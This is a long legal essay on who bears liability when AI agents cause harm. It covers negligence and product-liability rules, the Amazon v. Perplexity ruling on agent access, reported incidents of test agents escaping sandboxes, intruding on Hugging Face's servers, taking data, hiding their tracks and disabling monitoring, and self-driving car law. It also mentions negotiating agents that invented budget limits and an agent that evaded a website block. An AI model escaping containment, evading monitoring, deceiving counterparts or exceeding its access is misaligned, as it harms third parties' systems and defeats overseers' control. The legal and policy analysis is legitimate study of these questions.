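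AB 316 would matter more if the supermarket had been careless. Suppose the manager had stopped doing the weekly reviews in December, and the agent had then missed two icy nights before the fall. The supermarket might argue that the agent's independent decision broke the link between the missing reviews and the fall. AB 316 rules out that argument. The supermarket could still try to prove that, even if the reviews had continued, the manager would have noticed nothing or would not have replaced the agent in time, because that is ordinary evidence about causation.

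Courts will find it hard to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones. A company may not argue that the agent ignored the forecast on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would ignore the forecast, and a jury would hear much the same story either way. How much this weakens the statute depends on how specifically a court describes the harm that the company should have foreseen.

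Herbosch argues that it is enough for the category of harm to be foreseeable. Everybody knew that people slip on ice and that the agent sometimes failed to order salt, even if nobody could have predicted its decision that night. This is the standard approach in negligence, and it makes it much harder for defendants to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. Knowledge about how AI agents behave makes that argument harder still. When Gervais and Nay set AI agents to bargain over software licences in 100 simulated negotiations, the agents invented budget limits. A company that now sends an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers can hardly call it unforeseeable when the agent lies about the budget.

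### Utah and the European Union

Utah has had a related but narrower rule since 2024. A company accused of breaking a law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement or carried out the offending act. According to Gervais and Nay, the same legislation requires companies to disclose their use of generative AI in some dealings with consumers.

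If a furniture shop's chatbot invents a 90-day refund policy, the Utah rule stops the shop from blaming the chatbot. Consumer protection laws already forbid businesses from misleading their customers, so removing that excuse may be enough to decide the case. But if one of those laws requires the business to have known that the statement was false, the rule does not establish that it knew. The rule is also irrelevant to the customer in the car park, because nobody misled them.

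The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would help her far more. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless.

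If the supermarket were in Innsbruck and had bought the agent after the deadline, the customer could sue the developer. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She would argue that anyone can expect a salting system to act on a forecast of rain and frost. The developer would reply that nobody can expect perfection, and that its agent has outperformed every caretaker on record. She probably has the better argument, because the directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

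The directive also requires the court to presume a defect, or its role in the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and she can show that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. In many countries a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence seems unlikely to help a developer that had counted the misses and told its customers about them.

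Moffatt would have got nothing under the directive, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It also does not normally apply to a deployer like the supermarket, unless the deployer has substantially modified the product. The European Commission had proposed a second directive that would have made causation easier to prove in negligence cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal, so each country's own law still governs those cases.

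### Whether liability law is broken

The customer's $8,000 bill is a good test of legal scholars' theories, because only some of them would get it paid.

Herbosch thinks AI agents fit existing liability law reasonably well. He regards them as tools, considers their unpredictability less of an obstacle than other scholars suppose, and thinks it is a mistake to discuss them in terms of vicarious liability. Yet he accepts that the victim bears the loss when the developer has behaved reasonably. He considers that a bad outcome because victims usually could not have prevented the harm. He would make developers strictly liable for most such harm, with exceptions such as when a well-informed deployer chose to take the risk.

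Courts could partly solve this problem by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would remove the need to prove carelessness. In the Lake Tahoe case, this would work only if the customer's lawyer found something wrong with the data. Herbosch's claim that the law copes with AI therefore means only that judges know which rules to apply, and those rules leave the customer to bear the loss.

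He also explains how a customer can lose even when the developer was careless. Suppose the developer rushed its testing and sold an agent that missed three icy nights in 1,000, when a careful developer's agent would have missed two. Two of those three misses would have happened anyway, so there is only about a one-in-three chance that the carelessness caused her fall. A civil court normally requires a probability of more than one in two, so she would lose.

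Some American courts relax this requirement in medical cases through a doctrine called loss of chance, which lets them award compensation in proportion to the probability. Herbosch suggests extending such doctrines to AI. On these figures the customer would receive a third of her $8,000, or about $2,667.

Mukherjee and Chang are more pessimistic about current law. They argue that an AI system's autonomy hides the human choices behind it and lets the user, the deployer and the developer each claim that they neither intended nor foresaw the harm. Their remedy, "operational agency", uses the system's observable features as evidence about people. The goal developers gave the system is evidence of their intent. What the system could predict is evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

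Suppose the agent logged a 70 per cent chance of ice that January evening and still ordered nothing. Mukherjee and Chang would not let the developer call the accident unforeseeable, because its own system had calculated the risk. If the agent had logged 1 per cent, and no reasonable test would have revealed the flaw, they would find nobody at fault and the customer would bear the loss. They defend that result as protection for developers who act in good faith.

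The log is weaker evidence of foresight than they suggest, because nobody was looking at the 70 per cent figure on the night it appeared. It is much better evidence of a missing safeguard, since a line of code could have ordered salt whenever the figure passed 50 per cent. Developers might also respond by recording less. A court could discourage that by treating good record-keeping as part of reasonable care, as Herbosch proposes for other reasons.

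Gervais and Nay would make the supermarket compensate the customer. As in fraud cases, they would attribute the AI agent's conduct to the company behind it, without giving the agent any legal status. By analogy with vicarious liability, they treat the instructions given to an AI agent as something like a job description. This agent's job was to decide when to salt the car park, so the supermarket is liable for the decision. They compare this to the law on animals, which holds the owner of a dangerous animal liable regardless of what the animal intended.

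They present this as possible under existing law, which is doubtful. Vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a tort. To apply it here, a court would have to compare the agent's decision with what a careful caretaker would have done, and treat any shortfall as a tort even though no person committed one. A court could do that, but it would be creating a new rule.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give the best reason for taking it. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they have replaced a human agent with an AI one. The supermarket unintentionally gained this kind of advantage when it replaced a caretaker, whose carelessness it had to pay for, with a program whose mistakes it does not have to pay for.

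But their article also supports the opposite result. They want to hold AI to objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's actual state of mind, and they explain that this means requiring reasonable care from the people and organisations that build and use it. When they discuss chatbots that defame people, they compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. On that approach, a court would ask whether the developer and the supermarket took reasonable care. Both did, so the customer would lose.

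The comparison with a human works best when the software has taken over a job that people used to do, because a court already knows how a careful caretaker behaves. It would be of little use for a program that adjusts 10,000 prices a minute, because no employee ever did that. Where the comparison does work, it is not especially harsh on companies. The supermarket would pay for accidents on two icy nights in 1,000, after years of paying for accidents on up to nine in 1,000.

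Insurance could cover the remaining losses without a dispute over fault. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund, and Herbosch suggests insurance or public subsidies where AI benefits people who have not paid for it. The cost need not be high. If one in twenty missed nights led to an $8,000 injury, the agent's two misses per 1,000 icy nights would cost an average of 80 cents a night.

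## Amazon v. Perplexity, the Hugging Face intrusion and who "accesses" a computer

Negligence law covers carelessness, but the main American hacking law requires intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Victims can also sue under it if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

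"Whoever" includes companies, as it does under the Dictionary Act. The CFAA also defines "person", listing individuals, firms, corporations and public bodies and ending with "legal or other entity". A lawyer trying to bring software under the CFAA would have to fit it into "other entity", which a judge would probably read as other kinds of organisation. "Accesses" is harder to interpret because the CFAA does not define it, and a 2026 case about online shopping depended on its meaning.

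### Who went into the shop

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "buy me toilet paper on Amazon" and leaves the Assistant to do it. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site and tried to block it. Perplexity got around the block by not sending the label that would have identified the agent.

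Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. The judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even though the customers had asked the Assistant to enter their accounts.

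That ruling applied a framework from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises. Facebook users had voluntarily given their passwords to Power, a website that brought social media accounts together. Facebook told Power by letter to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power's access after the letter was unauthorised, even though the users still wanted it.

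Perplexity appealed and argued in its opening brief, reported in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), that an agent directed to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person who visits the site with a browser. The injunction was on hold by early April, and the Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4.

Court staff wrote in their summary of the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help. If Perplexity had not accessed the computers, it could not have accessed them without authorisation, so the judges did not need to decide whose permission counted. Amazon's claim under California's own computer-access law failed for the same reasons.

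### Where the software runs

The conclusion depends on how Comet works, which the judges described in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). When the user asks for toilet paper, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site, and the browser follows them. Perplexity's servers therefore exchange data only with the user's computer and, as The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* notes, Perplexity does not itself communicate directly with Amazon's servers.

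Access cannot depend only on which machine made the connection. Suppose a thief in another country takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to log into a bank. The thief's computer exchanges data only with the laptop, and only the laptop contacts the bank. Nobody would say that the laptop's owner had accessed the bank and the thief had not. Hackers often route their work through other people's machines, and most of them would be acquitted if only the connecting machine mattered.

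The obvious difference is that Comet's user asked for the purchase. The judges relied on this too, observing that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user as well as instructions from Perplexity. So the ruling seems to rest on two facts together, that the user's own computer made the connection and that the user had told it to.

Both facts can change without the customer noticing much. A rival agent might run on its developer's servers. The customer types the same request and closes her laptop, and one of the developer's machines logs into Amazon with her password. This closely resembles *Power Ventures*, where Power's own servers connected to Facebook. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore warns about agents that connect directly from a company's servers. If Amazon had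 written to that developer beforehand, the developer would have a much weaker defence than Perplexity, even though the customer made the same request.

It is odd for liability under a hacking law to depend on where a shopping agent runs, since the location changes neither Amazon's objection to the agent nor the customer's wish to use it. Still, the distinction gives developers a clear rule to follow, and it matches the ordinary idea that a company enters a computer system when its own machines connect to it.

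Users can also give less specific instructions. "Buy me toilet paper on Amazon" names the shop and the product, but the café owner in the earlier example only told an agent to keep the kitchen stocked, and the agent chose which wholesalers' websites to visit. An agent with a standing instruction like that comes closer to operating "wholly independently", and a court would find it harder to say that the owner, who was asleep, had accessed each site.

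### What the ruling means for users and websites

The decision treats the Assistant as a tool. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, read it as holding that the software is not a person under the statute, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) traces this to the word "whoever", which has to refer to a person. Courts read "individual" the same way in patent law, which left DABUS's inventions with no inventor, but in this case the customer is a person who fits the statute's description.

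Amazon had also argued that the Assistant's access should count as Perplexity's. ZwillGen (2026), a law firm, notes how little case law there was on that question. The argument has some merit because Perplexity trains and runs the model that picks every click, and in contract law the drafters of the electronic transactions statutes attributed a machine's acts to whoever operates it. But their rule also supports attributing the access to the customer, since she uses the machine to buy something.

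Customers now bear more legal risk, at least in theory. Amazon had not withdrawn its permission from them, so they were entitled to enter their own accounts, with or without help. But if Amazon closed a customer's account for using an agent and she sent Comet back in with her sister's password, she would be the person accessing Amazon without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit said in *Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability. Retailers are also unlikely to sue customers over their purchases.

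The café owner whose agent crashed a wholesaler's website is probably not liable under the CFAA either. Anyone may visit that site, so even if the owner "accessed" it, the access was authorised. The Act's separate offence of damaging a computer by sending it commands requires intent.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines about it. The judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, on an early record about one product. Wilson Sonsini points out that they did not claim to be creating a new legal regime for AI agents and that they left tort claims open. Amazon might not succeed with those. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), unwanted electronic messages are a trespass only if they damage the computer or interfere with how it works, and a single order placed by an agent does neither.

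Commentators had expected the trial court's reasoning to fail. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, repeats an earlier description of the reasoning as "a shockingly poor effort". A further request from Amazon failed in September, leaving the company to pursue the case in the trial court without an injunction.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

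In Amazon v. Perplexity, no one disputed that someone wanted to visit Amazon. Two weeks before the Ninth Circuit's decision, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which no one seems to have wanted.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had left a supposedly isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they tried to take data and cover their tracks. No human had told them to break in. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had similarly entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

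The Ninth Circuit's reasoning offers OpenAI little protection on the word "accesses". No customer had asked for anything. OpenAI had built the agents, started them and set their task, so if any person accessed Hugging Face's servers, it was OpenAI. The difficulty is that the statute also requires the person to have accessed them "intentionally".

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that it take any long report on the incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

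The substitution works because federal courts hold companies criminally responsible for what employees do at work partly for the company's benefit, and count the employees' intent as the company's. This rule dates from a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway that gave illegal discounts. Under it, an OpenAI engineer who broke into Hugging Face to do well in a test could have made OpenAI guilty too. Without the engineer, there is no guilty employee whose intent counts as OpenAI's. According to 葉, Ohm told the senators that AI agents' conduct is hard to punish under current law when no human intended a crime.

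Ohm's exercise gives a less damning result when applied to Anthropic's incidents. Techdirt explains that some of Anthropic's prompts had told the models that everything around them was a simulation, which was untrue because of a configuration error. The Justice Department's policy, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A human tester who had been assured that the target was fake would not have known them. So even a law that treated software exactly like an employee would probably have left some of these intrusions unpunished.

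### Whether anyone meant to get in

Courts have applied the CFAA to self-spreading programs for decades. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It spread faster than he expected and crashed machines across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the prosecution had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation but not that he meant to harm them.

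People who ask why nobody has charged OpenAI often mention Morris. He did not choose each computer his program entered, but he wrote it to get into other people's computers. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to stay inside the test. The comparison would be much closer if a developer had told an agent to collect data from a competitor and left it to work out how.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents could do. After several incidents, he said, a company can hardly deny knowing.

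This is a good argument for recklessness and a fair one for knowledge, but the Act requires intentional access. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the hacking law, and a Senate report explained that the forbidden conduct must have been the person's "conscious objective". A company that tests its agents knowing they sometimes escape may be behaving badly without intending them to escape. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the current statute.

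The company's records might still show that someone intended the access. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped. If an engineer saw that agents were inside another company's servers and let them continue in order to see what they would find, a jury could conclude that the engineer intended the access from then on. An alert showing only that an agent had left its test environment would prove far less, because an agent could leave without entering Hugging Face's servers.

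Without such evidence, the rule applies to nobody. Alston & Bird (2026) note that a human who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* makes the point about white-collar crime in general, where the people around a misbehaving agent may have been negligent at worst. This is a clear example of a responsibility gap, because the agents did what Congress wrote the Act to prevent and OpenAI admits that they did it, yet there may be no offender under the statute.

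The gap extends to civil claims, since a victim suing under the CFAA must prove a violation of it. Hugging Face could not rely on carelessness instead, because the Act expressly bars suits under it for the negligent design of software. California's AB 316 would not help either, because it only removes a defence, and the plaintiff must still prove intent.

The White House cannot supply the missing intent either. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave directions to the Secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War. Representative Ogles mentioned the order when opening a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on AI and cybersecurity. A president can tell the Justice Department which cases to take first, but its prosecutors must still prove every element of the offence. Techdirt relays TechCrunch's suggestion that the department might be keener to prosecute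 if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is testing state law instead. On September 29, it sued OpenAI under California's computer-access statute. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group is not seeking money, only an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

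The California statute's wording makes it somewhat easier to reach a company that set an agent going, because one of its offences covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. The company must still have acted knowingly. OpenAI could also object that only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can bring a civil claim under the statute, and the group owns none of Hugging Face's servers.

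### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, on two theories that don't require the state to find a hacker. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law and that the company's practices are a public nuisance.

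California accuses OpenAI of what people at the company did, or failed to do, before any agent escaped. The central charge in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removes protections from models while experimenting with them, and that it chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. Company officials allegedly told the office that they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

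The state also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by promising strong safeguards that it did not have. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta says that OpenAI then obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

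OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told Boone that since the incident the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. Those steps may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak answer on liability, because a practice can be unfair even if every competitor does it.

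The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the "persons" it binds clearly include companies. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended any harm, and a statement can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the speaker did not mean to deceive anyone. An AI agent's state of mind is irrelevant, because the business practice was to run the agents in poor conditions and tell people that the conditions were good.

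The state has to be careful about claiming that conduct was "unlawful", because that claim depends on a violation of another law. If Bonta's lawyers relied on a hacking statute, they would have to prove the mental state it requires, which would bring the same gap into their own claim. "Unfair" avoids this problem but is vaguer, and OpenAI will no doubt argue that nobody could have known in advance what that standard required of a research test.

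Public nuisance is an old doctrine about harm to the community, such as a factory's pollution of a river. In 2017, a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was hazardous. The companies had to know of the danger when they promoted the paint, but not which children would swallow it. OpenAI's alleged knowledge that its models were dangerous could meet the same requirement, without proof that anyone foresaw the attack on Hugging Face.

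The nuisance claim still looks like the weaker one, because lead paint was on the walls of many homes, while the agents entered the private servers of particular organisations. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, but a court may require more than possible danger to find a nuisance.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, return the money that people and organisations lost, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for the company. If each user who saw a misleading safety promise counted as a violation, a million users would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

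Hugging Face might receive little of the money. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law generally returns what the defendant took from someone, and an intruder does not receive the money a victim spends on cleanup. To recover those costs, Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence or trespass. AB 316 would help it in such a suit, but California courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss.

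### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law. Hawley chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke, and said there that the principle was simple: "if you break it, you pay for it." Soon afterwards, the two senators introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

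Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA and set different mental-state requirements for operators and developers. In 葉's account, an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

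The operator's standard, as described there, mixes knowledge and recklessness, which criminal law normally keeps separate. A person acts knowingly if they are practically certain of a result, and recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway. If operators have to know that their agent will cause damage, a company that merely hoped for the best would avoid liability, much as it does now. If awareness of a serious risk is enough, the bill would do much more, and Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents would be strong, because a company that has already watched its agents escape can't claim to be unaware of the risk.

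The developer's standard is negligence, which would close most of the gap because nobody would have to intend the access or know about it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both operator and developer, so a prosecutor could use whichever standard was easier to prove, and would almost certainly start with the developer's. OpenAI could hardly claim it had no reason to know that its models could hack. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and its engineers would have to explain why they had thought the test environment was secure.

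Almost any capable model can now do some hacking, so the words "should have known" would exclude few developers, and liability would depend mostly on what counts as reasonable. This is a problem for companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot restore them. A jury would have to decide whether making the model downloadable was itself unreasonable.

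Negligence is also an unusual basis for a crime. Murphy has said that executives could face prison if their companies' products cause damage. American courts usually presume that a criminal statute requires some awareness of wrongdoing, unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A 1975 food-law case is a partial precedent. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, without proof that he had meant to break the law, but his fine was only $50 on each of five counts. Imprisoning an executive because engineers misjudged a test environment would go much further, and a civil penalty would be easier to defend.

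Bailey doubts that Congress should amend the CFAA at all, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. He has a point about drafting, since a separate standard for "AI agents" would invite argument about whether a given program is one, and would leave a company using an old-fashioned automated script under the stricter test of intent. But the present wording is neutral only in form, because the intent it requires was nearly always present when people did the hacking.

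The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. Until Congress acts, a company in Hugging Face's position has its best chance against a developer under state law, and federal prosecutors need to find a person who wanted the agents to get into the company's systems.

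## Self-driving cars and laws that name a "driver"

Most traffic offences do not depend on intent, so a driver who runs a red light has usually broken the law even if they did not notice the light. But traffic law mostly applies to a "driver" or an "operator", and a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat.

American regulators first had to decide who the driver was under the rules for car design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for new vehicles, which defined a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals.

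### NHTSA's letter to Google

Google suggested that NHTSA could ignore rules that mention a driver, treat the self-driving system as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position. NHTSA (2016) replied in February 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

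Treating the software as the driver solved only some of Google's problems. One standard requires controls that the driver can operate and warning lights that the driver can see. Google did not have to put the controls within a passenger's reach, but NHTSA had no way to test whether a light was "visible" to a computer. Another standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and the agency noted that the system would have "neither feet nor hands". NHTSA could not remove that requirement by reinterpreting the word "driver", so Google would need an exemption or a new rule.

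The letter did not address who pays a speeding fine or compensates an injured cyclist. IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver* pointed out that it left the rules of the road unchanged. NHTSA could call software a driver with little risk because its equipment standards place no duty on the driver. The standards use the word to specify where manufacturers must put equipment, and the manufacturer must certify that the car complies. A company was therefore responsible whichever reading NHTSA chose. In traffic law the driver owes the fine, so under the same reading a police officer would have to issue the ticket to the software.

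Federal rules still deal mainly with equipment. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels, and in September 2025 it announced plans to revise others, including those on wipers and lights. The House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate did not. A House subcommittee considered a new version in early 2026. The states are largely responsible for licences and traffic fines.

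### Texas

Texas adopted a deeming provision in 2017. Under the earlier version of the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, the owner of the driving system was "considered the operator" when assessing compliance with traffic laws, even if the owner was a corporation or was not in the car.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced that rule in September 2025. Now "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle", and any citation goes to the vehicle's owner. If the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, the citation goes to the company that holds it. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, commercial operators need an authorisation, but people who own a self-driving car for personal use do not.

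If a driverless taxi in Austin passes a school bus that has stopped to let children off, an officer who sees it writes the ticket to the taxi company. The fine for a first offence is between $500 and $1,250, the same as for a human driver. The Austin school district counted at least 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025.

A lawyer could still contest the ticket. The school-bus law requires an "operator" to stop, and the operator is now the software. The new clause provides that the company "shall be issued" the citation, but not that the company committed the offence. The 2017 wording left less room for this argument because it made the owner the operator, and therefore the offender. A court would probably make the company pay anyway, since a ticket that binds nobody would be pointless, but a few more words in the statute would have prevented the argument.

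The company could also lose its authorisation, but only if the state finds that the vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. A car that ignores stopped school buses probably meets that test, because a child may be crossing the road. Even then, the state must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem, and the taxis can keep running in the meantime.

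If a family owned the car and it was driving itself, the family would get the ticket, even though they did not write the software and perhaps none of them was in the car. They would have to try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the state would have no authorisation to suspend.

### California

California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, does not treat anyone as the driver. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set the details in its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and officers have been able to issue these notices since July 1, 2026. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. "Manufacturer" includes a company that fits self-driving technology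 to another company's cars, as Waymo does.

If a Waymo taxi illegally passes a school bus in San Francisco, Waymo gets a notice and nobody pays a fine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) observes that a notice carries no specified penalties, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. The notice also does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) therefore overstates the new power when it describes police as able to "cite AV companies for moving violations".

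The notice is better understood as a report to the regulator. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV told reporters that it would investigate each notice and could restrict, suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer failed to fix the problem. One weakness is that the DMV relies on the company to forward a complaint about itself, because the officer leaves the notice in the car after a traffic stop.

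California is more lenient than Texas about a single school bus violation, but it can be much harsher about a fault that recurs across a fleet. The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

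On November 11 the DMV restricted Waymo's permits, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in California. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones in May, and the company's corrections had not kept it from happening again. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Its cars can still use surface streets, and the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

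The DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways by narrowing the company's permits, so it did not have to decide who had been driving or whether anyone at Waymo had been careless. Waymo could ask for a hearing, but the ban would stay in force in the meantime. Suspending a human's licence removes only one bad driver, but a fault in shared software can appear in any of Waymo's cars, so restricting the whole fleet was also sensible.

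The DMV had been able to impose such partial restrictions only since that April. Before then, it could formally only suspend or revoke a permit. When robotaxis from another company, Cruise, obstructed emergency crews in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. Cruise lost its driverless permits later that year, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company allegedly misrepresented the crash to the DMV.

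Federal equipment law can also affect a state permit. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend a permit for vehicles under an open recall of their driving system, so the DMV could use a federal recall to take the cars off city streets as well.

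None of this compensates anyone. A road worker injured in the closure would have to bring a separate claim, for negligence or product liability.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a company to take responsibility for each self-driving car before the car goes on the road. This "authorised self-driving entity" is a person with general responsibility for ensuring that an authorised vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and it must be of good repute and good financial standing. The main provisions are not yet in force, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the expected date for full implementation as the second half of 2027.

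A car that needs nobody at the controls will also have a licensed operator. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives this operator tasks other than driving, such as keeping the car roadworthy and responding to breakdowns.

Suppose a self-driving taxi in Britain drives past a school crossing patrol holding up a stop sign. The self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, and the government may suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation because the car "has committed a traffic infraction". Although that wording describes the car as the offender, the car itself has no legal obligations. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lists sanctions that include fines and orders to comply or provide redress. If the taxi hits a child, the insurer has a role in compensating the family under a 2018 Act, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains.

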